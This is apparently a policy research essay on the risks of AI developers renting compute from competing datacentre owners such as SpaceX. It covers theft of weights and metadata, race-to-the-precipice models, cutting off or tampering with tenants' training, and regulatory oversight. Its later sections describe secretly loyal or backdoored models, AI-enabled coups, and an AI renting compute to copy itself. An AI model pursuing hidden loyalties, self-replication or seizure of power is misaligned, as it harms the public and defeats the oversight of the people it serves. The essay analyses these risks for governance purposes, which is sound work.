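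But he was speaking to investors and had a reason to describe demand as strong. Few companies can pay $3.1 billion a month, and according to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX had cut prices for smaller customers. The three-month figure also depends on new tenants not minding what had happened to the last one. If they did mind, the site might stay empty longer or rent for less.

Existing tenants might leave too. The table adds the rent that Google and Reflection AI pay, and then an invented $10 billion in legal damages, to show how much each changes the result:

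| What SpaceX would lose if caught | Total loss | Gain needed at 10% chance of detection | Gain needed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rent for three months | $9.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Anthropic's rent for a year | $37.2 billion | $3.7 billion | $11.2 billion |
| All three tenants' rent for a year | $50.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| The same, plus $10 billion in damages | $60.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $18.0 billion |

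The loss would be slightly less than the rent, because an idle datacentre uses less electricity. The chance of detection matters as much as the rent, but nobody knows what it is. It depends heavily on how many people take part. If each participant independently had a 2% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance of exposure would be 18% with ten participants and 64% with 50. One manager can read a power report alone, but copying a large model's weights would probably take several people.

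The gain is also uncertain, but it could be large for a company that spends as much as SpaceX. Its capital spending reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. If half of that went on AI, a stolen technique that cut the need for new equipment by 10% would save about $1 billion in one quarter. That would exceed the lowest threshold in the table but not the others.

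Knowing the date of a competitor's next launch is worth far less than having its model weights. But the owner already collects this kind of information, and the tenant would almost never find out that a manager had used it, so even a small gain is enough to make using it worthwhile. On this calculation, the owner is much more likely to use metadata quietly than to steal weights, though that doesn't show it has done either.

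Amazon and Google could lose much more than rent. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that they also resell Claude and own shares in Anthropic. Their other cloud customers might also leave if they learned that a competitor's data was not safe. SpaceX's rental business is newer and has fewer large tenants, so it has less of a reputation for data security to lose.

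### How easily a tenant could leave

Once the minimum periods end in early 2027, Anthropic could punish SpaceX for suspected misuse without proving it, because it can leave on 90 days' notice for any reason. Its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft mostly don't allow this, so if it suspected one of them of misuse, it would probably have to prove a serious breach or keep paying.

Anthropic can credibly threaten to leave SpaceX only if it can get computing capacity elsewhere. Musk said SpaceX had looked for outside capacity to run its own models and found none, even on old H100 chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are either open to termination or depend on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance. Anthropic expects to make nearly all of those payments after September 2027, months after it can first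 give notice to SpaceX. If it left early, it might have to limit customers' use of Claude.

Cape Fear Advisors nevertheless expect the SpaceX agreements to be the first that Anthropic would drop, because they cost more per month than its other commitments and it plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. As that capacity arrives, Anthropic will find it easier to leave, which would give SpaceX a stronger reason to keep Anthropic's trust. But SpaceX would also have less future rent to lose if Anthropic was going to leave anyway.

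### Whether reputation and contracts are enough

Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure already restrains owners. SpaceX's AI division brought in about 52% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a single proven theft would give every large developer a reason to avoid renting from it. Dinneen and Vagle note that business leaders have already rebuked AI developers on suspicion alone, so a supplier's reputation can suffer before anyone proves wrongdoing.

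Tenants have also behaved as if they accept the risk. Anthropic knows far more than outsiders about how SpaceX separates its machines, and within six months of the first deal it agreed to more than double its spending. Google, which has long experience of running datacentres, also rents from SpaceX. OpenAI had the most reason to distrust Musk's companies, yet it decided a new contract was enough to let SpaceX offer OpenAI's best models.

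These decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. Compute was so scarce that a developer might rent from a company it distrusted and try to limit what that company could see. OpenAI sold SpaceX access to its models without handing over the weights, which is much less risky than running the models on SpaceX's servers. Musk's public assurances have also not always held. eWeek reported that when the Anthropic deal became known, he said SpaceX would use Colossus II entirely for Grok and its other products. Outside developers have since rented space there.

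Dinneen and Vagle doubt that reputation would stop a company that expected to keep its misuse secret, or one so powerful that customers had no alternative. They place more hope in competition, because a customer with several good suppliers can refuse bad terms. Contracts therefore protect datacentre tenants least when large clusters are scarce, because a developer desperate for capacity has little power to demand strict wording or inspections.

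The law would punish some kinds of misuse more readily than others. American trade secret law protects information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't know it. Dinneen and Vagle explain that the company must identify the particular secret, which is difficult when a competitor has learned general lessons from millions of prompts. A developer could easily identify a set of weights, which is a specific file, and a copy on the owner's servers would be strong evidence. A training technique is harder to trace once the owner's engineers have rewritten it.

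Even a successful lawsuit might not undo the damage, because once a company has trained a model on stolen information, nobody can reliably remove it from the weights. A court could order the company to delete the whole model, but Dinneen and Vagle think this is unlikely because the penalty would seem out of proportion. They consider compulsory payments to the victim a possible alternative.

Contracts may not cover metadata. Dinneen and Vagle studied the standard terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers, which restrict the use of "Customer Content", meaning what customers put in and what the model returns. They found it unclear whether that term includes patterns of behaviour, metadata or summaries that the AI company derives from customers' activity. A datacentre contract with the same wording might protect a tenant's weights and prompts but leave the owner free to study the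 tenant's power use, traffic and chip-hours.

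## How insight into rivals could lead to catastrophic harm

An owner that studies a tenant's power use, or even steals one of its techniques, harms one company commercially. Catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths or a small group's lasting seizure of power, would require much more. It could follow if the owner neglected safety in a race against its tenant, copied a dangerous model without its safeguards, exposed several developers' models to the same thief, or used its control of the datacentre to weaken or corrupt its competitors. No public evidence shows that a datacentre owner has done any of these four things, so the case for each risk relies on argument, formal models and historical parallels.

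### Racing against a tenant

For racing to end in catastrophe, the owner must be able to tell from what it sees of its tenant how close the race is, and a close race must lead one or both companies to take fewer precautions. The skipped precautions must also be ones that would have prevented a powerful AI from causing a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the closeness of a race to build powerful AI affects safety. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s; otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

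Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know everything about each other and that the leader's capability is greater by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can match its score only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. It compares two payoffs:

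Overtaking: s − Δ

Letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)

The follower stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it sets its safety at Δ ÷ e, or at 1 if that is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at an enmity of 1 and 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster is therefore 80% in the first case and 60% in the second, even though the more capable team wins both times.

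Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
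| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Each team's capability is a random number between zero and the figure in the second column. A higher figure means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If teams that know their own capability also learn their rival's, the risk can rise, but it falls in the third row, where enmity is low and skill matters less.

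A datacentre owner can see its tenant while the tenant sees little of the owner, and none of these cases covers that one-sided view. The formula for teams that know only their own capability gives a rough idea of what would happen if the tenant didn't realise the owner was watching. At an enmity of 1, such a team sets its safety at half its capability, so a tenant with a capability of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.5 and score 0.5.

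An owner with a capability of 0.6 that couldn't see its tenant's position would choose a safety level of 0.3 and lose. With that information, it could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.1, raising the chance of disaster from 50% to about 90%. But an owner with a capability of 1 that saw its tenant had only 0.4 could raise its safety level from 0.5 to almost 0.8 and still win. Averaged over all capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is about 63% when only the owner can see its rival's position, slightly below the 67% when neither team can see the other's. On these assumptions, seeing a rival's position is dangerous mainly when the owner is behind but close enough to overtake.

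The race model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption by adding a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A team ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. With the enmity and range of capability in their main example, full information was riskier than private information only when m was above about 6. Below that, luck mattered so much that even close rivals gained little from cutting corners.

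Accurate information can also calm a company that wrongly believes it is losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A developer that could see that its rival's training runs were modest might similarly decide that it had time to test its own model properly.

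In the space race, by contrast, the United States gave little priority to the speed of its satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, and put its own satellite into orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't show which reaction is more common. The researchers leave spying on rivals, which most resembles a datacentre owner's position, to future research.

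They do consider the case where the losing team can also cause a disaster, as a developer could by releasing a dangerous model a month after its competitor. In that case, both teams spend less on safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

The weakest premise of the racing argument is that the owner would know how close the race is. It can see the timing and rough size of a training run, but not how good the resulting model is. An owner that sees a huge training run and overestimates the result might rush for no reason, as the United States did when it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Partial information could be more dangerous than none or full information, but none of these studies tested that case.

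### Copying a model without its safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that behaviour is stored in its weights. They also use safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers, customer identity checks, and logs that staff review for misuse. A datacentre owner that copied only the weights would not have the external safeguards, and it could retrain the model to stop refusing.

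Developers need some versions of their models without training them to refuse harmful requests, so that they can measure what their AI could do if misused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it trains research-only models to be helpful even when a request would lead to unsafe answers. If a tenant kept such a model on rented servers and the datacentre's owner copied it, the owner would not need to remove any safeguards.

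The owner might also lack the tenant's knowledge of the model's flaws, because test results and warnings about unreliable behaviour are in reports and in the heads of the tenant's staff. An owner that used a copied training technique to build its own model would have to repeat the safety research, and it might release the model before doing so.

Copying could also make a company more willing to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when countries deploy a technology before learning how to limit its dangers. If the rivals were only moderately hostile, or the country behind was not very capable, that country used the risky technology only if it caught up with the leader. Stealing a capability is a quick way to catch up, so a company that would otherwise have waited might deploy it.

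For this to end in catastrophe, the owner would have to obtain a readable copy of a rival's model, and somebody would have to use it for something like attacking essential infrastructure or developing a biological weapon. A company that rents out datacentres has no obvious reason to do either. The danger would come more from an employee, a customer or a second thief who gained access to a copy that its developer couldn't monitor or switch off. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that some technologies, including biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If they are right, even one uncontrolled copy could matter.

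The weakest premise is that the stolen copy would be more dangerous than the models the owner already had. A rival owner can run its own advanced models without safeguards, so it gains little from one that is slightly better. Theft would make the biggest difference if the tenant were far ahead or had a powerful unreleased model. Davidson and colleagues note that developers have used models internally for months before releasing them.

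A stolen finished model also keeps some of its safety training, so it might be safer than one the owner had built in a hurry. Davidson and colleagues mention theft as one reason the number of leading developers might grow, which would make it harder for any one company to dominate the others. Theft could therefore make a seizure of power less likely, even though it could also make misuse more likely.

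### Several developers' models behind one door

A thief who breaks into a shared datacentre may be able to steal from several tenants at once. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which stores models and data for many AI developers, shows that shared hosts are targets. A datacentre where several companies train or run their most advanced models would be a more valuable target.

This path to catastrophe requires that several dangerous models are on the same site and that a single insider or intruder can reach more than one of them. At Colossus II, where SpaceX has trained Grok 5, the most likely pair is Claude and Grok. Reflection AI also rents there, but it plans to publish its weights, so stealing them would matter less. Public descriptions of Google's contract don't show whether Google runs its best models on SpaceX's chips.

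One reply is that a few well-guarded sites may be safer than many weak ones. The best protection is expensive, and four companies can share the cost of guards, inspections and specialist staff. The table compares different arrangements for four developers, each with one model, using invented figures for the annual chance of a break-in:

| Arrangement | Chance of a break-in at each site | At least one model stolen | All four stolen |
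|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate sites | 5% | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| One shared site, equally well guarded | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One shared site, less well guarded | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A well-guarded shared site is safer if one stolen model is enough to cause a catastrophe. Separate sites are safer if the main danger is losing every model at once, for example because defenders would need at least one AI they could be sure nobody had tampered with. The first row also depends on the four break-ins being independent. In practice, many sites use the same Nvidia chips and similar software, so one flaw could expose several of them.

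Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios for the future of AI, and their ratings show a similar trade-off. They rate the risk of misuse as low if the United States runs a single national AI project, and high if private companies continue with little regulation. But they rate the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime, or some other irreversible harm, as high under a national project and medium with private companies. These ratings are judgements, and they concern a single developer. Companies that shared a guarded building could remain competitors, which would avoid some of that concentration of power.

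Today's rental market doesn't give AI companies the security benefit of keeping their models at fewer sites. Anthropic uses four large suppliers, and each one that runs its latest model needs a copy of the weights. Renting from SpaceX as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft adds another place where Claude could be stolen. Renting from SpaceX would reduce the number of such places only if Anthropic stopped running its best models elsewhere.

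The argument is weakest where it assumes that an intruder could move from one tenant's machines to another's. Competent tenants use separate keys, accounts and networks, so an intruder in Anthropic's servers should not be able to read Grok's. The most likely routes between tenants are the systems and staff the owner manages for all of them, such as firmware updates, repair staff and the system that assigns machines to customers. A tenant could ask the owner which of these it shares with others.

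### Cutting off a tenant

A datacentre owner that knows a tenant is near the end of a large training run knows when losing the cluster would hurt the tenant most. It could act on this by stopping the service, reclaiming the chips for its own models, or secretly altering what the tenant is building.

SpaceX may have a right to reclaim capacity in addition to the ordinary 90-day notice. According to NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026), its contract allegedly allows it to take back the computing if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity". NDTV suggests that Musk could use this right against a version of Claude he considered politically biased, but such a use would go much further than the reported wording. It is not publicly known who would decide what counts as harm. SpaceX could also use the right to stop a dangerous AI, which is one argument for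 giving datacentre owners a part in overseeing developers.

The effect of a cut-off depends on how much of the tenant's computing comes from that owner. SpaceX disclosed in June that it was supplying Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Anthropic's total use in December 2025, before the SpaceX deal, was 1,190,000 H100-equivalents. If each SpaceX chip counts as one H100 and Anthropic's other supplies stayed the same, SpaceX's share was:

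325,000 ÷ (1,190,000 + 325,000) ≈ 21%

This figure is rough, because some of SpaceX's chips are faster than an H100 and Anthropic's other suppliers have also added capacity. Measured by cost, the share may now be much larger. If Bloomberg correctly identified SpaceX's biggest customer, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone in the third quarter of 2026 were about nine-tenths of what it spent on all its computing in the second quarter.

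Losing a fifth of its computing capacity would hurt Anthropic but wouldn't shut it down. It could move customers' requests to its other suppliers, probably with tighter usage limits. Replacing the lost capacity would take time. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic turned to SpaceX after Amazon and Google could not bring new capacity online quickly enough.

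Training a model is more vulnerable to a cut-off than serving customers, because a training run can't continue on whatever spare chips are available. If Anthropic kept recent copies of the unfinished model elsewhere, it would lose only a few hours of training, but it would still need another large cluster. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's would also mean adapting the training software. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic could finish many runs or arrange a move. A sudden cut-off in breach of contract would do far more damage. A court might take months to order a remedy, and a start-up that rented from only one owner might not survive the cut-off.

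SpaceX currently has good reasons not to cut Anthropic off. It stated in its filing that it had enough capacity for both its own AI and its tenants, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips. Colossus 1 would also be of limited use for Grok if SpaceX still can't connect it properly to its other datacentres. But these reasons could disappear if SpaceX came to expect more from its own AI than from rent.

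### Tampering with a tenant's model

An owner that altered a tenant's model could do more damage than one that switched it off, because the tenant would go on using and selling it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading developer with strong hacking abilities could sabotage its competitors' training runs, and might even make a competitor's model secretly loyal, so that the model appeared to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. They consider such attacks risky, and more likely if a government supported them or if nobody could trace them. A datacentre owner would already have some of the access that an outside developer would need to gain by hacking.

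Sabotage would be much easier than creating a secret loyalty. Someone with access to a tenant's servers could damage saved files or introduce faults that made training fail. A secret loyalty would have to survive the tenant's tests and influence the model's behaviour in situations nobody had planned for. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in response to a few chosen inputs. In 2025 they judged that the deceptive behaviour researchers could train into AI was still basic and easy to discover.

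A tenant can also detect a crude change to a finished model by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights with one from a copy held elsewhere. This doesn't work during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and there is no correct copy to compare them with. The tenant would instead have to check that the training data and software were unchanged and, if it suspected a problem, repeat part of the run on another company's machines.

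### From control of datacentres to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group could use AI to take control of a country, including an established democracy. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI that could replace them would remove this restraint.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier: AI that openly puts one leader's orders above the law, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to AI that is better than human experts at hacking, designing weapons and planning. A datacentre owner's power over its tenants could contribute to the last two.

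Control of computing matters because it determines how many AI systems a group can run. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the largest AI company could have about 10^23 operations a second by 2030, and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17. If AI needed as much computation as a person to do the same work, that company could run:

10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 1 million copies, at the low end

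10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10 billion copies, at the high end

An owner that used half of its chips and rented out the rest could double its AI workforce by reclaiming the rented chips, and its tenants would lose the computing power the owner gained. More computing power can also make each copy of an AI perform better. OpenAI's o1 model raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80% when it was allowed to compute for longer before answering.

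A short delay to a competitor might then have lasting effects. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research completely, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years did. If that is right, an owner that fully automated its research first and cut off its tenants for 90 days could gain a lead they might never close. Its chief executive could restrict the best models to a few people and direct most of the computing to their projects.

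The group would still have to turn this advantage into political power. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including hacking into military robots, building new weapons in secret, and supplying the armed forces with secretly loyal AI. They point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. Governments can reduce the risk by buying military AI from several independent developers. That protection would be weaker if all the developers trained their models in one company's datacentres, although the company would still have to get past each developer's checks separately.

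The argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, and they do not say how many people would want to seize power this way. Its weakest premise, when applied to datacentre owners, is that cutting off tenants would leave the owner without a rival of equal strength. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI and Google each used more than twice as much computing power as xAI. If SpaceX had cut off Anthropic then, OpenAI and Google would probably have benefited most.

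Google, the largest owner of AI computing, is in a stronger position than SpaceX, although its contract with Anthropic makes it harder to cut Anthropic off lawfully. It would still face OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which all have large supplies of computing, either their own or from other owners.

A government could put pressure on several owners at once. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among those most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and warn that national security could be a plausible excuse for restricting some developers. A president who wanted to stop a particular developer might only have to order the few companies that own large AI datacentres to stop renting to it, without controlling the developer's staff or models.

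## Using datacentre owners to oversee AI developers

Few companies own large AI datacentres, so a government could also enlist them to check whether developers follow safety rules. Regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves, and developers have commercial reasons to leave things out. A datacentre owner keeps its own records of who rents its chips and how much computing they do, and it can notice a large training run before the model is finished.

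*Governing Through the Cloud* compares this with duties that governments already place on other businesses. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines have to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for datacentre owners and judged in 2024 how feasible each one was:

| Role | What the owner would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
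|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect buildings, hardware and networks against theft and sabotage | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and the computing they use | High, since owners already keep most of these records |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared | Likely for identity, large training runs and total computing; impossible for training data or safety tests without reading the customer's files |
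| Enforcer | Limit or cut off computing when a developer breaks the rules | High for a whole account; impossible for a single model without reading the customer's files |

If the law required developers to notify the government before any very large training run, the datacentre owner could ask a developer for proof of notification before giving it access to the chips. If the developer declared that it would train several small models but the owner's records pointed to one very large run, the owner could alert the regulator.

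### What an owner would collect and report

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe how such a scheme could work in the United States. "Know your customer" is the banking industry's term for verifying who a client is. Datacentre owners would verify the identity of customers that use very large amounts of computing, keep records and look for fraud. They would report to the US Department of Commerce any customers that match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government.

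Owners already collect much of this information, including customers' legal names and where they log in from. For the few customers large enough to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients. These can include commissioning an intelligence report on the client's ultimate owners.

Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, because owners bill by the chip-hour and can convert one into the other. For a limit of 10^26 operations, with chips that have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of it:

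10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach that limit in about 29 days, and a limit of 10^25 in about three.

The government would have to revise the threshold regularly, since better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies that may be unable to comply. He adds that many thresholds written before reasoning models would not have covered those models. He would regulate companies instead of individual models. Datacentre owners could apply that approach quite easily, because they already organise their records by customer.

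Egan and Heim also see an advantage over export controls, because a datacentre owner can stop renting out computing at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after it has gone abroad. Identity checks might also help against an AI system that tried to rent computing to run copies of itself, because the system would have to pass as a legitimate company.

### What the law requires now

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to creating such duties. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Companies also had to disclose the location of any cluster with a fast internal network and a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. That speed takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the rule would probably have covered Colossus 1.

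The order also required the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. The department proposed rules for this in early 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rules would bind companies only if the department issued a final version. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described customer checks by cloud companies as a proposal made by others.

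The laws now in force mainly regulate developers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises two of them. California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Neither threshold obliges a datacentre owner to tell a safety regulator about a tenant's training run.

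The EU requires owners and operators of datacentres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to file reports for environmental reasons. According to Heim and colleagues, these reports cover energy use, data traffic and the amount of data stored and processed. Owners therefore already send a public authority some of the figures a safety regulator would want, but for the whole datacentre rather than for each tenant.

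### When the overseer is a competitor

Heim and colleagues worried mainly that a datacentre owner and a developer with close financial ties would collude to hide a training run, because both profit from rapid progress. An owner that competes with the developer may instead be tempted to find fault with it. Amazon and Google have both incentives, since they compete with Anthropic and own shares in it.

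When a datacentre owner trains its own models, there is also no separate owner to check them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's use of its own computing power, and they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections to enforce them. Without such measures, a regulator would have an outside check on Anthropic's work at Colossus but would have to rely on SpaceX's own account of Grok.

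Acting as verifier would give a datacentre owner a legitimate reason to ask its rivals for more information. An owner can tell from power and network readings that a tenant is training something large, but it has to guess what. Heim and colleagues suggest that owners ask customers to declare the purpose of their large workloads. A tenant that answered truthfully would tell its competitor which run was its next flagship model.

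Checking for training runs split between several suppliers would reveal even more, because the owners would have to combine their records. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX would pool information about Anthropic that each now sees only in part. Ball warns that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and concludes that a third party has to handle the sharing.

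Selective reporting would be hard to prove. One way to protect privacy is for owners to report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, but this leaves them to decide what counts as reasonable. An owner could report every oddity in a rival tenant's work, and the tenant would have to face an investigation even if it had done nothing wrong. An owner could also stay silent to keep a valuable customer. SpaceX might be tempted either way, because Anthropic is both a competitor and probably its largest source of revenue. Numerical triggers, such as a fixed number of chip-hours, would leave less room for either kind of abuse.

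SpaceX reportedly has the right to reclaim computing if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, which would make SpaceX an enforcer under a private contract. There is little public evidence for this right. NDTV called it alleged, and outsiders can't check the wording because SpaceX did not file the contracts with the markets regulator. The exit terms both companies have disclosed are ordinary notice periods. When Musk wrote in May that SpaceX might need the capacity back, he cited a shortage of computing, not harm.

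If the right exists, it would mainly save time. A harm clause might let SpaceX act at once, without the usual 90 days' notice, which would be far too long to wait if a model were attacking hospitals or power stations. But SpaceX would be judging a competitor's product, and a finding of harm could free hundreds of thousands of chips for Grok.

Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on when developers may use computing at a given scale, a clear division of authority between government and industry, and an appeals process. They also list measures milder than a complete cut-off, such as stopping only the suspicious workload. When the datacentre owner competes with the developer, a law could go further and let the regulator decide whether to cut off service. The owner might still suspend service for a day or two in an emergency, but the law could forbid it to use the freed chips itself until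 the regulator had ruled.

### Oversight that tells the owner less

The simplest way to keep a tenant's declarations from the datacentre owner it competes with is to send them only to a regulator. The owner would separately submit its billing and usage records, and the regulator would compare the two. The regulator could also add up one developer's computing across all its suppliers without telling any of them the total. The technology exists, but the regulator may lack the legal powers. Heim and colleagues found that American emergency powers covered foreign customers, and that the Defense Production Act let the government demand information from domestic companies but did not provide for continuous checks.

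An outside auditor could check things that aren't in billing records, such as whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised. Ball proposes private bodies that the government would authorise and supervise. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Several bodies would compete, which might tempt them to be lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against that.

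Ball designed this scheme to certify developers, but an auditor could also inspect a developer's code and logs inside a rival's datacentre and tell the rival only whether the developer had passed. Cloud companies already hire outside assessors to check their security under FedRAMP, an American government programme, so they are used to this kind of inspection.

Confidential computing could let a tenant prove a fact about its work without showing anyone its weights, code or data. The tenant and the regulator would agree on a small checking program, which would run in the protected environment with the tenant's model or data. The hardware would then sign the program's fingerprint and result, such as the model's score on a particular safety test, and the regulator would check the signature.

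According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use as of 2024. One published method for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier. The physical attacks of 2025 also showed that an owner that extracted a chip's signing key could forge a result. If the regulator also required the tenant's signature, an owner could not frame its tenant with a forged report, but the two could still forge one together.

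A zero-knowledge proof proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't depend on a secret inside a chip. Heim and colleagues mention it as a possible way for regulators to verify, without entering the datacentre, how much computing a company used, but they list it as a subject for research.

| Design | What the owner would newly learn | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
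| Owner and tenant report separately to a regulator | Nothing | Technically ready; needs legal powers and expert staff |
| Government-authorised auditor | Whether the tenant passed | A proposal for AI developers; outside security audits of clouds already exist |
| Proof signed by hardware | Nothing, if the result goes only to the regulator | Suitable chips are on sale; not fully validated in commercial use as of 2024 |
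| Zero-knowledge proof of computing used | Nothing, if the result goes only to the regulator | Research |

Under all four designs, the owner would keep the power readings, invoices and traffic figures it already has. Separate reporting is the most practical design to start with, because it needs no new technology and removes the owner's excuse for asking the tenant questions.

### Privacy and the limits of watching inference

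Egan and Heim argue that owners can count a customer's computing without sacrificing privacy, because they already have the figures. This is true of the count, but passing records to a government creates new risks. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to hand over access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers might move to clouds in other countries to avoid similar demands. A scheme limited to a few very large developers would avoid many of these problems, since data protection law mainly protects individuals, not companies.

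Monitoring inference is more intrusive than monitoring training and probably less effective. Ansari points out that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked American order depend entirely on training. A company that trains a frontier model books a cluster for weeks or months, so the owner has time to check the customer's identity. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs, and an owner that only rents out machines doesn't know who sends them.

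A cloud company that resells a model does know its customers. Goemans and colleagues think it would do best to combine several weak signals. If a classifier flagged dangerous content just as a customer's computing use rose sharply, the company could inspect selected logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. But a reseller that also makes models would then be reading conversations with a competitor's model, as Amazon and Google may already do in some cases.

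Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. These 15 are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a company that runs models and has the resources of a state. A regulator could therefore use these tools with Anthropic or Amazon, but not to control a company determined to deceive it.

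### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also avoid oversight by training a model across several smaller sites instead of in a large datacentre. In a newer training method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites, so the sites don't need a very fast network between them. In theory, an internet connection of less than 100 megabits a second is enough, which is thousands of times slower than the links in a modern datacentre.

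Rahman simulated a developer that buys its own chips and hides them in small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. That is the registration limit in the strictest proposal he found, for an international agreement that would also ban training above 10^24 operations. He allowed the developer about two years and calculated the cheapest way to pass that limit, the EU's and California's:

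| Threshold, in operations | Small sites | Cost of hardware | Computing that would give an equally good model in one datacentre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed agreement) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

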